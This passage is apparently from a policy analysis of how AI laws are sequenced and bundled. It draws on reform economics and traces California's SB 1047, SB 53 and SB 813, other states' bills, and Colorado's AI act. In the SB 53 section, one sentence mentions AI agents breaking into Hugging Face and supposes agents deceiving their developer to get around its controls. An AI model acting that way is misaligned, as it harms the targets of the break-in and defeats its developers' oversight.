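Joel Hellman's *Winners Take All* (1998) studied the same transitions and drew nearly the opposite lesson about early winners. Hellman found that much of the obstruction came from people who had already gained, rather than from the short-term losers, such as workers and pensioners, whom reformers had expected to cause trouble. Managers of state enterprises sold goods at free prices while still buying inputs at controlled ones, bankers profited from unstable money, and local officials kept competitors out of their markets. These winners did not want to return to central planning, but they tried to stop reform halfway because going further would have ended their profits. Governments that faced more political competition tended to reform further.

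Hellman's argument and Dewatripont and Roland's can both be right, because some early winners gain from the next step and others lose. A company that sells safety audits gains when a legislature extends audits to more developers. A developer that holds one of the first few licences to train large models loses when the legislature opens licensing to others. Both companies would defend the law that first benefited them, but only the auditor would help to pass the next one.

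Martinelli and Tommasi (1997), in *Sequencing of Economic Reforms in the Presence of Political Constraints*, consider reforms that hurt well-organised groups that can veto them. If the government cannot commit in advance, they conclude, "only far-reaching reforms (even if quite costly) have hope of success". They suggest this explains why several Latin American countries chose radical reform.

For example, suppose that AI developers and safety advocates can each block any bill. If a single national rulebook replaced state laws, the developers would gain 3 and the advocates would lose 1. If testing duties were introduced, the advocates would gain 3 and the developers would lose 1. With both measures, each side would gain 2. But if the rulebook passed first, the developers would veto the testing duties to keep their full gain of 3. Expecting this, the advocates would veto the rulebook. If the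 testing duties came first, the developers would veto them for the same reason. So the measures can't pass one after the other in either order, but a single bill with both would pass.

The disagreement with Dewatripont and Roland is therefore about what is blocking the reform. Small steps help if people are unsure of the results and a majority decides. If organised groups know exactly what they would lose and each can stop the bill, a step that favours only one of them will not pass.

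A reform can also stall because its first stage succeeded. *Walk the Line* (Jain, Majumdar and Mukand, 2013) models a reform with two stages, where whoever holds the majority after each stage decides on compensation. Suppose the first stage gains 40 of 100 workers 6 each and costs the other 60 workers 1 each. The 60 use their majority to tax each winner 3, which pays them 2 each and leaves them 1 ahead. A second stage would turn 15 of them into winners, but the 55 winners could then abolish the tax. Each of the 60 would have a one-in-four chance of gaining 6 and a three-in-four chance of losing 1, which is worth 0.75 on average. They already have 1, so they vote to stop, although the second stage would have added 105 to total income.

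If the first stage had produced only 20 winners, the second would have left the losers with 65 votes and control of the tax, so they would have voted to continue. They would also have voted to continue under a weaker state. If the government could collect only 1 from each of the 40 winners, the 60 losers would be about 0.33 worse off after the first stage and would prefer to risk the second. These figures are invented, but they follow the paper's reasoning. Jain and colleagues find that a more capable state makes a reform harder to sustain when people learn only gradually who has won. They use the model to explain case studies of Peru and Argentina in the 1990s, where opposition emerged after the early reforms had gone relatively well.

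Generous payments to workers displaced by AI could make the recipients wary of any later law that would reduce their number and influence. An early success also does not prove that the next vote will be easier.

### Packaging: the same provisions, different results

Legislators can also change the result by deciding which provisions go in the same bill. In a simple example, three groups of equal size each vote as a block for whatever benefits them. One provision limits what chatbots may do with children, and another makes developers pay for the creative work they use to train their models.

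| | Parents | Creators | Employers | Total | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot limits | +3 | −1 | −1 | +1 | Fails 1 to 2 |
| Payment for creative work | −1 | +3 | −1 | +1 | Fails 1 to 2 |
| Both in one bill | +2 | +2 | −2 | +2 | Passes 2 to 1 |

Each provision has one enthusiastic supporter and two mild opponents. Combining them lets parents and creators trade votes, which political scientists call logrolling. They could also trade votes on two separate bills, but the group whose bill passed first could then vote against the second. A single bill solves this commitment problem because neither group can get its provision without the other's.

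The trade could still collapse. Employers could offer to support the chatbot limits if parents dropped the payment to creators. Parents would then get 3 instead of 2, and employers would lose 1 instead of 2, so the amendment would pass. But creators and employers would both prefer no law to the chatbot limits alone, so they would vote down the amended bill. Parents and creators would then want to bring back the original bundle, and the cycle could repeat indefinitely. The result depends on which vote comes last. A bundle like this therefore needs leaders who can prevent votes on amendments. Otherwise, an opponent could defeat it just by proposing to remove one part.

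Logrolling can also pass bad laws. If each provision cost each of its two opponents 2 instead of 1, it would reduce total income by 1. The bundle would be worth +1 to parents, +1 to creators and −4 to employers, so it would still pass by 2 to 1 despite a total loss of 2.

The next example, which has the opposite result, involves the general public, employers who use AI, and frontier developers. Developers pay for a testing law, which also benefits employers slightly. Employers pay for audits of automated decisions, which benefit developers slightly, perhaps because developers sell the auditing tools.

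| | Public | Employers | Developers | Total | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing of frontier models | +3 | +1 | −2 | +2 | Passes 2 to 1 |
| Audits of automated decisions | +3 | −2 | +1 | +2 | Passes 2 to 1 |
| Both in one bill | +6 | −1 | −1 | +4 | Fails 1 to 2 |

The bundle is worth twice as much as either provision, but it fails because two groups with different complaints both have a reason to oppose it. If the legislature votes on the provisions separately, it passes both and enacts the same law it would have rejected as a bundle. Employers and developers could prevent this by agreeing to vote against both bills, which would spare each group a loss of 1. But each would be tempted to vote for the bill that suited it, so the agreement would be hard to keep.

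Dewatripont and Roland (1992), cited by Jain and colleagues, recommend this kind of "divide-and-rule" for reforms that require layoffs and need majority consent. The government imposes losses on one minority at a time, and each time the rest vote in favour. The tactic works just as well for a harmful programme. A legislature that let employers automate one occupation after another could get a majority for every step, even if most workers had lost by the end.

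Whether bundling or splitting works better depends on who gains and who loses from each provision. Bundling helps when each provision greatly benefits a different small group. Splitting helps when the same group gains from every provision while the losses fall on a different minority each time. A sponsor therefore needs to know how each provision would affect each group, which is usually harder to find out than whether the bill is popular.

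### When a partial rule makes things worse

If a legislature splits a bill, it may pass only one part, which can do harm even if the whole bill would have done good. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how this can happen in a model with two companies. A developer builds a general-purpose AI system, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical advice. The developer brings the system to safety level b₀ at a cost of b₀². The specialist can raise this to b₁ at a cost of (b₁ − b₀)². Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share revenue equal to b₁.

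If the developer and the specialist share revenue equally and face no regulation, the developer stops at a safety level of 0.25, where another unit of safety would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The specialist then adds 0.25 for the same reason, and the product reaches 0.50. Each makes a profit of 0.1875. Now suppose a law requires the specialist, but not the developer, to bring the product to at least 0.49, slightly below the level it reaches without regulation. The developer can then spend nothing on safety, because the law will force the specialist to make up the difference. The specialist does all the safety work, stops at 0.49 and barely breaks even.

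| Rule (revenue shared equally) | Developer's safety level | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.046 |
| Specialist must reach 1 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

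The law becomes more harmful as the floor falls from 0.49 to just above 0.375. Below that, the developer earns more by ignoring the law, and safety returns to 0.50. Laufer and colleagues prove that however the two companies divide revenue, as long as both get some, there is a floor on the specialist alone that reduces safety. That floor must be below the safety level the companies would have reached without it, because meeting a higher floor would make the product safer.

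Floors on both companies make the product twice as safe as without regulation and raise both profits. The companies could not have achieved this by agreement. If the developer had spent enough to reach 0.5, the specialist would have done best to stop at 0.75, leaving the developer with a profit of only 0.125. The law makes each company's promise to the other believable, so both have a reason to ask for it. This motive is different from wanting to raise rivals' costs.

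The mechanism works only if the developer can leave work to somebody further down the chain, so it is mainly a warning about laws that regulate only those who adapt or use AI. In a simulated case with one developer and three specialists, Laufer and colleagues find that a floor on the developer alone slightly improves safety in all three uses, while a floor on the specialists alone reduces it in two. The result also holds in many simulations where companies can invest in performance as well as safety, though the size of the effect depends on the costs assumed. The model treats safety as one number that customers can see and pay for, and assumes perfect enforcement. These assumptions suit a medical chatbot better than the risk of a catastrophe, which customers cannot observe and which falls mostly on other people.

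A weak first rule could also make later ones harder to pass. If safety fell after legislators regulated only the specialist, they might conclude that regulation does not work, when the problem was that they had left out the developer. The developer might also resist extending the law to itself because, like Hellman's managers and bankers, it would gain from a half-finished reform. In Laufer and colleagues' own version of the example, where the companies bargain over how to share the revenue, the developer makes about 0.37 when the law covers only the specialist and 0.25 when it covers both.

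## California: the vetoed SB 1047 and the narrower SB 53

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote two bills to reduce the risk that the most capable AI models will cause a catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, which imposed lighter duties, a year later. Because the author, the governor and the risk were the same, comparing the bills gives fairly good evidence of which duties a frontier safety law could include and still be enacted in California. The comparison is weaker evidence about omnibus bills, because SB 1047 imposed many duties but did not cover hiring, chatbots or copyright.

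### What SB 1047 required

As passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to any model that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing power to train, and to costly modified versions of those models. Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol with tests for whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm". Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from a model committing crimes with little human supervision. A developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

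SB 1047 would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours. The attorney general could have sued for damages. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could also have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training computation, or up to 30% for later violations. For a model whose training computation cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million.

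The bill also covered companies that train no models. Cloud providers would have had to identify any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, keep records for seven years and be able to cut that customer off. The bill would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve changes to the thresholds, and it planned CalCompute, a public cluster meant to widen access to computing power.

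The Assembly passed the bill by 48 to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, an encyclopedia entry. (Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* gives 41 to 9 for the Assembly, possibly an earlier count.) *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) describes strong resistance from Silicon Valley, including OpenAI. The Chamber of Commerce urged Newsom not to sign the bill. After losing in both chambers, the opponents could stop it only if Newsom vetoed it. Overriding his veto would have taken 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill had received.

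### The governor's reasons

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, made two main objections. He thought that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to everything a large model did, even basic functions, whether or not anyone was using it in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence of how AI capabilities were developing. However, he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he rejected leaving the matter to the federal government.

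Newsom also notes in the message that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. That gives a governor reason to weigh the companies' costs more heavily, because their jobs and taxes are in the state, while most of the people who would benefit from a lower chance of catastrophe live elsewhere. Three groups that had backed the bill, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, also pointed to effects beyond the state. Their joint statement, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world.

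Newsom's two objections apply almost equally to the law he signed a year later. SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and reserved its heaviest duties for companies with revenue above $500 million, so it concentrates even more on the largest developers. Its requirements also do not depend on how anyone uses the models. Newsom may have come to accept a focus on the largest models, found its flaws tolerable once the duties were lighter, or objected mainly to the duties all along. The veto message alone is not enough to tell which, but the first explanation does not fully account for the changes between the two bills.

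### From the expert report to SB 53

Newsom got the evidence he had asked for from a group of experts he commissioned, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which delivered its final report in mid-2025. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes the report's strong emphasis on transparency and reporting, which Wiener wrote into SB 53 within weeks. The Senate had already passed an earlier form of the bill in May. The floor analysis in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) shows that the Assembly added the safety duties by amendment, so senators voted on them only at the end of the session.

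Wiener also negotiated, appealing directly to the major AI companies and working with the governor's office, according to the press report *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025). OpenAI and Meta did not publicly oppose the new bill, and Anthropic endorsed it near the end of the session. The Assembly passed it with 59 votes, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records a final Senate vote of 29 to 8.

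The Senate vote for SB 53 was almost the same as the 30 to 9 vote for SB 1047. Support grew in the Assembly, but SB 1047 had enough votes to pass there too. Cutting the duties mattered mainly because it changed the governor's decision and reduced the companies' opposition.

### The two bills compared

The table sets the text of SB 1047 beside that of SB 53, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces.

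| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training computation | Over 10^26 operations; heaviest duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Written protocol that satisfies a duty of reasonable care | Published framework, which the developer must follow |
| Release | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published report on the model |
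| Shutdown capability | Required | No duty |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No duty |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Cloud providers | Must identify large customers and keep records | No duty |
| Penalty | Up to 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30%, plus damages | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Employees generally, and contractors and advisers who work on critical risks | Employees responsible for managing safety risks |
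| New oversight body | Board of Frontier Models | None |

SB 1047 would have required large developers to take reasonable care, whereas SB 53 requires them to publish their safety practices. Each must publish a framework explaining how it tests for catastrophic risks, what it does about them and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It must report the results when it releases a model, and every few months it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any risks from using its models internally. A developer violates the law if it breaks its own framework or misleads the public about it. The law specifies the framework's topics but leaves the standards to the company, so a company can lower its risk of a violation by promising less.

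The legislature wrote in SB 53 that the major developers were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily, so the law adds little cost for them. The public gains mainly because the attorney general can now enforce promises that companies could previously drop at will, though the penalty is small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and 0.005% for one that takes in $20 billion.

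SB 53 also requires developers to report fewer thefts of a model's parameters. SB 1047 would have required a report if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, whereas SB 53 requires one only if the theft leads to death or injury. A break-in like the one OpenAI's agents carried out at Hugging Face in July 2026, if it injured nobody and caused no catastrophe, would probably have to be reported only if the agents had also deceived their developer to get around its controls.

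### Who gained from each cut

For most of the SB 1047 duties that SB 53 dropped, the only indication of whose opposition led to the change is who would have had to pay to comply. Dropping the customer checks relieved cloud providers. Moving the threshold for the heaviest duties from training cost to revenue relieved start-ups that raise a lot of money before they earn any. Publishers of open-weight models gained from the loss of the reasonable-care duty, which had extended to copies that other people modified. The shutdown duty had posed little threat to them, because the final text of SB 1047 limited it to models under the developer's control. Meta had published its Llama models with open weights, which may help explain its silence on SB 53. Every large developer gained from the removal of the audits, the release ban and the larger penalties.

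OpenAI changed its position most clearly. It resisted SB 1047, stayed publicly neutral on SB 53, and after the signing called SB 53 "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government" if the state implemented it correctly (SiliconANGLE, 2025). OpenAI evidently still preferred a federal law. Companies kept arguing about which government should set the rules long after most of them had stopped resisting disclosure.

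The removal of audits is the best-documented change. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) records that an intermediate version of SB 53 required annual independent audits of large developers, with the results sent to the attorney general. The bill passed without that clause. Legislators also removed audit clauses from a bill on bias in health-care AI and from two bills on companion chatbots. As of July 2026, California had not enacted any requirement for an independent audit of an AI system.

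The committee's staff quoted a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations, which said that the auditing ecosystem was "virtually non-existent" and had no agreed procedures or professional rules. The staff concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of any framework for deciding who may audit and by what standards.

The same associations mostly did not support a bill to build the framework, which casts some doubt on this explanation. SB 813 proposed a state commission to write auditing standards. The trade association TechNet opposed it because it would add to a patchwork of state rules. The Chamber opposed it unless it was amended, arguing that seven commissioners could not have the expertise to cover every industry. Each objection is reasonable, but an opponent who finds a different fault with each proposal may object to audits in general.

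Newsom's call for evidence does not explain the deletion either. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes outside evaluation as one of the main recommendations of the governor's own experts. Their report therefore favoured both disclosure and outside checks, but only disclosure became law in 2025. The shortage of auditors may have been part of the reason, but the cut was also what the companies' associations wanted.

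### Auditing as a second step

SB 813 originally offered AI developers legal protection in return for accepting an inspection, which is compensation in the sense of the previous section. According to the successive texts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the first version, from before SB 53 became law, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the courts would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Legislators later dropped the presumption and replaced the scheme with the commission that the Chamber disliked, then dropped the commission too.

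Newsom signed the reduced bill on 9 September 2026. The text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", private bodies with expertise in assessing the risks of AI. These bodies may charge the companies they assess, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The law states that no developer has to hire one. If somebody sues over harm from a model, an audit under the new standards is relevant but not conclusive evidence. That protects developers much less than the presumption in the first version, which also placed more obligations on them. The Senate first passed the bill by 31 to 7 and later approved the voluntary version by 37 to 0.

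Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day. CIO Dive describes it as a state registry for AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* analysed a version that required auditors to enrol before doing any audit required by state statute. As of July 2026, no California statute required such an audit, so a registry on those terms would cover nobody until the legislature required audits.

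California moved from disclosure to building a supply of qualified auditors, and may later make audits compulsory, but this sequence seems to have been planned only from 2026, when McNerney and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan paired their two bills. Wiener had wanted disclosure and auditing together, and asked for audits in both SB 1047 and SB 53, but auditing came second because it could not pass earlier. Some evidence for an earlier plan comes from the press release by Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, which presents SB 813 as a recommendation of the governor's panel put into law.

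The improvised order may still be good sequencing in Dewatripont and Roland's sense, because registered auditors would want a law requiring companies to hire them. But developers could cite the voluntary scheme as a reason against a compulsory one. It is too early to tell, because the criteria are not due until 2028.

SB 53 also cannot fully explain the growing interest in audits, because other things changed at the same time. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory testing of frontier models by qualified third parties, as in aviation safety. In a passage that the committee's staff quoted, he argued that regulation should now go beyond transparency because the risks had grown. The passage does not mention any experience with California's disclosures.

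### Whether the narrow model travelled

In his signing statement, Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's legislature had already passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Bloomberg Law's *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Disclosure Requirements* (2025) noted that Governor Kathy Hochul was considering it when Newsom signed SB 53. She signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Mondaq, a legal news service, reported in April 2026 that the law would take effect on 1 January 2027. The threat of a veto seems to have led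 to a narrower law in New York, as the actual veto did in California, but without the year's delay.

In May 2026 the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which largely copies SB 53, including the $500 million threshold, and adds the audits that California had dropped. By July Governor J. B. Pritzker had signalled that he would sign it. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, give it the material it needs and publish a summary of its findings. The auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", although California's business associations had argued that no adequate standards for AI existed.

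A year after SB 53 passed without an audit clause, two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, publicly supported the Illinois bill, whose audit requirement would fall mainly on themselves. The first section proposed this kind of support as a test of sincerity. The audits would be fairly cheap for companies of their size, and an audit of compliance with a company's own framework is easier to pass than a test of whether its model is safe. Still, the support is hard to explain as an attempt to burden small rivals, since the bill's threshold exempts them.

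Utah's HB 286, a similar bill by the Republican representative Doug Fiefia, used the same two thresholds as SB 53 and also required a public safety plan, incident reports within 15 days and whistleblower protection. It took up a popular cause as well by requiring child protection plans for large chatbot services. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026, a White House office wrote to the Utah Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill then died in the Senate.

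The Utah bill imposed roughly the duties that OpenAI and Meta had declined to fight in California, so the burden on companies is unlikely to explain its failure. The difference was that the White House, which opposed state AI laws in general, had influence over the Republicans who ran Utah's legislature. No amendment could have met that objection. Newsom, a Democrat, had little to lose by ignoring the White House. Utah's Republican voters apparently did not share the White House's view or did not care much about it, since in June Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%.

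IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map* suggests that disclosure laws could spread where comprehensive state laws have met resistance from business and the federal government. Events in New York and Illinois support this. Utah's experience suggests that a light-touch bill can overcome business resistance and still fail because of federal resistance. Federal preemption may also override the laws that passed if Congress adopts it.

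### The objection to regulating models at all

Some critics think both of Wiener's bills regulate the wrong thing. In *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, an essay written for the newsletter Hyperdimensional while SB 1047 was pending, Dean Ball argued that government should regulate what people do with AI, not the models themselves. His argument concerns what happens to a regulator after a bill passes, so it applies however well the bill is drafted.

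Ball assumes that AI will threaten the income of politically powerful groups such as doctors, lawyers and teachers, and that regulators respond to political pressure. He then imagines an agency created to prevent catastrophes from frontier models. If serious attacks do happen, he expects the FBI and other agencies to take over. If they don't, the new agency has little to do and has to justify its budget. In his example, parents start to replace public schools with AI tutors, and the teachers' unions and their allies in the legislature ask the agency for help because it has authority over the models that run the tutors. The agency finds fault with a developer's safety paperwork, perhaps sues, and gets more staff and wider powers in return. Over ten or twenty years, Ball expects such a regulator to block many useful applications.

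Ball's argument is also about distributive conflict, but it concerns a different concentrated interest from the one that opposed SB 1047. He fears that established professions will use a safety law to protect their own work from AI. He thinks the burden of the bill would eventually fall on pupils, patients and clients, who had no reason to attend a hearing on catastrophic risk.

The mechanism Ball describes needs an agency with discretion, a vague standard and a way to expand. The draft of SB 1047 that he criticised had all three, including a power to lower the computing threshold for modified models with no minimum cost. The final text added a $10 million minimum. SB 53 goes much further towards meeting his concerns, because it has no dedicated regulator and no reasonable-care standard. State officials can recommend new thresholds, but only the legislature can change them. A governor could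 hardly use a duty to publish a risk framework to keep AI tutors out of schools. Ball's objection still applies in one respect, because the law singles out models by size and a future legislature could attach stricter duties to the same definition, as supporters of audits hope.

A reader of the essay replied that having no law would not prevent regulation, because legislators would pass something broader and worse after a scandal. The reader thought a minimal law might prevent this. In his veto message, Newsom, like Ball, wanted rules that depend on where and how people use AI. But rules that cover only use can backfire in the way Laufer and colleagues described, and they give the many firms that use AI a reason to oppose the bill.

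## Colorado and Connecticut: one law cut back, one bill passed at the third attempt

In 2024 two Democratic state senators, Robert Rodriguez of Colorado and James Maroney of Connecticut, tried to pass the same AI law in both states. It dealt with discrimination rather than catastrophe, and covered the use of AI in important decisions about people, such as hiring, lending and medical care. It therefore affected many firms that had never built an AI system. Colorado enacted the law in 2024, postponed it in 2025 and replaced it with a much lighter one in 2026, before the original took effect. Connecticut's bill failed in 2024 and 2025, and in 2026 the legislature passed a differently designed bill by a wide margin.

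The shared design came from a working group of about 30 state lawmakers organised by the Future of Privacy Forum, according to Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Colorado First State Law to Adopt Consumer AI Protections*. Rodriguez and Maroney worked to keep their bills identical so that other states or Congress could adopt the framework, according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. Colorado companies therefore had to keep track of amendments in Connecticut, which reached their own bill a week or two later. They complained about this in *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis* (2024), signed by the American Financial Services Association (AFSA), a lenders' group, and 15 other organisations.

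### What Colorado's 2024 law required

Suppose a hotel chain buys software that ranks job applicants. Colorado's act, SB 24-205, classed the software company as a "developer", the hotel chain as a "deployer", and the software as a high-risk system because it helped decide who got a job. It required both companies to take reasonable care to protect applicants from algorithmic discrimination, which occurs when an AI system unlawfully disadvantages people because of race, sex, age, disability or a similar characteristic.

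The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists what each company had to do to show reasonable care. The software company had to give the hotel chain the information it needed to assess the product, publish a summary of its high-risk systems, and warn the attorney general within 90 days of learning that the product had probably caused discrimination. The hotel chain had to run a risk-management programme, assess the system's impact, review it every year and publish a summary of its own. It also had to tell applicants that it was using AI, let them correct wrong data and, where technically feasible, have a person reconsider a rejection. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation, according to The Colorado Sun (2025).

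Some users of AI had already secured special treatment. Insurers complied automatically if they were subject to the state's existing rules on insurance algorithms, as did banks whose regulators examined them under comparable guidance. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB24-205* (2024) lists 17 witnesses at a House committee hearing four days before the final vote, and only one supported the bill as it stood. Eleven asked for amendments, including associations of technology companies, bankers, insurers and hospitals. Four opposed it, among them the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce and the state's main labour federation, the AFL-CIO. The summary doesn't give reasons, but the chamber and the unions probably had opposite ones, since the attorney general's office was worried that the bill had too few safeguards.

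The bill passed anyway, four weeks after Rodriguez introduced it, by 28 to 7 in the Senate and 41 to 22 in the House. By then Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, had threatened to veto the sister bill, and aides to Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, were urging Rodriguez to settle for a task force. Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reports that the Consumer Technology Association, a national trade group, was among those who asked Polis to reject the bill. Polis signed it on 17 May 2024 "with reservations", warning of a "complex compliance regime" and a patchwork of state rules that could deter competition. He was able to sign a law he disliked because it would not take effect until February 2026, and he asked everyone involved to improve it before then.

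### How the deferred date gave opponents a second chance

Less than four weeks later, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and Rodriguez himself promised in a published letter to revise the law before it took effect (State of Colorado, 2024). They would limit it to the riskiest systems, focus on developers rather than small companies that use AI within software they buy, and replace advance disclosure with investigations after a complaint. They were also open to further delay. The letter gave opponents who had lost the vote in May an official opening in June to seek changes.

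The deferral also meant that no rejected applicant had yet received an explanation or won an appeal under the law, so there were no satisfied users to defend it, while companies could already work out what compliance would cost. In Fernandez and Rodrik's theory, a reform that voters doubted can survive because the people it helps discover that they have gained from it, but Colorado's act never reached that stage.

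But the date also helped the law's supporters, because the act would take effect unless its opponents got another bill enacted. In April 2025 Rodriguez and Representative Brianna Titone introduced SB 318, which would have removed the reasonable-care duty, according to McDermott's *Colorado Fails to Amend Groundbreaking AI Law* (2025). A week later Rodriguez asked the committee to kill his own bill, which it did, 5 to 2. Mark Baisley, a Republican senator, had offered an amendment to delay the 2024 act until January 2027, but Democrats voted it down, according to The Sum & Substance's *In a surprise move, legislators kill bill to loosen AI regulations*. Polis, Weiser, the mayor of Denver and three of the state's members of Congress then wrote to the legislature asking for a delay.

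Near the end of the session, Titone and another Democrat, Yara Zokaie, defeated a final attempt to delay the law by offering amendments and talking until midnight. Titone argued that a looming deadline would make people work harder on a compromise, according to The Sum & Substance's *Late-night legislative drama attempts to extend deadline for implementation of artificial-intelligence regulations*. The deadline did bring the companies back to negotiations, but they did not accept what she offered.

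### The dispute over who pays for discrimination

Polis called a special session in August 2025, and Rodriguez used it to try again. Democrats, technology companies, consumer groups and unions negotiated over a shorter bill for five days. Alamosa Citizen's *Colorado special session leads to further delay of state’s AI law* describes the proposed compromise, which would have simplified disclosure, let consumers correct their data and changed how developers and deployers shared liability. The compromise collapsed because the negotiators could not agree on liability.

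The compromise would have made developers and deployers jointly liable for discrimination. In its usual form, joint liability lets a victim collect the full amount from either party. Suppose an applicant won $1 million, and a court found the hotel chain 70% at fault and the software company 30%. The applicant could collect it all from the software company, which would then have to recover $700,000 from the hotel chain, if the chain could pay. This would shift costs from deployers to developers, even if the total cost of discrimination stayed the same.

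According to The Colorado Sun, Rodriguez said that business, consumer advocates, labour and educators had come together but "big tech" had not. This probably overstates the agreement among businesses, because the Colorado Chamber of Commerce called the liability provision "harmful", according to Route Fifty's *Colorado delays implementing first-in-the-nation AI law* (2025). No other state had such a provision, and technology companies warned that AI development would leave Colorado.

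Facing defeat, Rodriguez cut his 13-page rewrite to a single change, which moved the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act* compares this to a find-and-replace. Titone withdrew as a sponsor and urged her colleagues to vote against the delay, saying that technology companies "do not want any liability". The delay passed, which gave the law's opponents five more months but left its duties unchanged.

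### The lawsuits and the replacement

Polis then convened a working group, which spent about six months writing a new framework. While the group's proposal was on its way to the legislature, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the 2024 act, arguing that it forced developers to adopt "ideological views" and regulated commerce between states. A few months after a presidential executive order against state AI laws, the Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April 2026. The department argued that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparities between groups while allowing discrimination meant to increase diversity.

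Three days later a federal magistrate judge stopped Colorado from enforcing the act, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026). The state had agreed to the pause, as Colorado Politics' *Updated AI regulation bill clears Colorado House and Senate* (2026) explains, and xAI agreed to delay its request for a longer injunction until the state had finished writing rules under the act or its replacement. The judge did not rule that the act was unconstitutional.

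Rodriguez introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The table compares the 2024 duties with the new ones, which take effect in January 2027.

| Duty in the 2024 act | In the 2026 law | Who had objected to it |
|---|---|---|
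| Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Removed | Technology and business groups; later xAI and the Justice Department |
| Risk-management programmes, impact assessments and annual reviews | Removed | Employers and other firms that use AI |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Removed | Polis, among others |
| Public summaries of high-risk systems | Removed | Colorado businesses that objected to advance disclosure |
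| Notice that a company is using AI in a decision | Kept | Consumer and labour groups wanted it |
| Human review of a bad outcome | Kept, "to the extent commercially reasonable" | Consumer and labour groups wanted it |

Until 2030, the attorney general must normally give companies 60 days to correct a violation before suing. A person harmed by an automated decision must receive a plain explanation of the software's role within 30 days. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies this to education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services, although some of these sectors have special terms.

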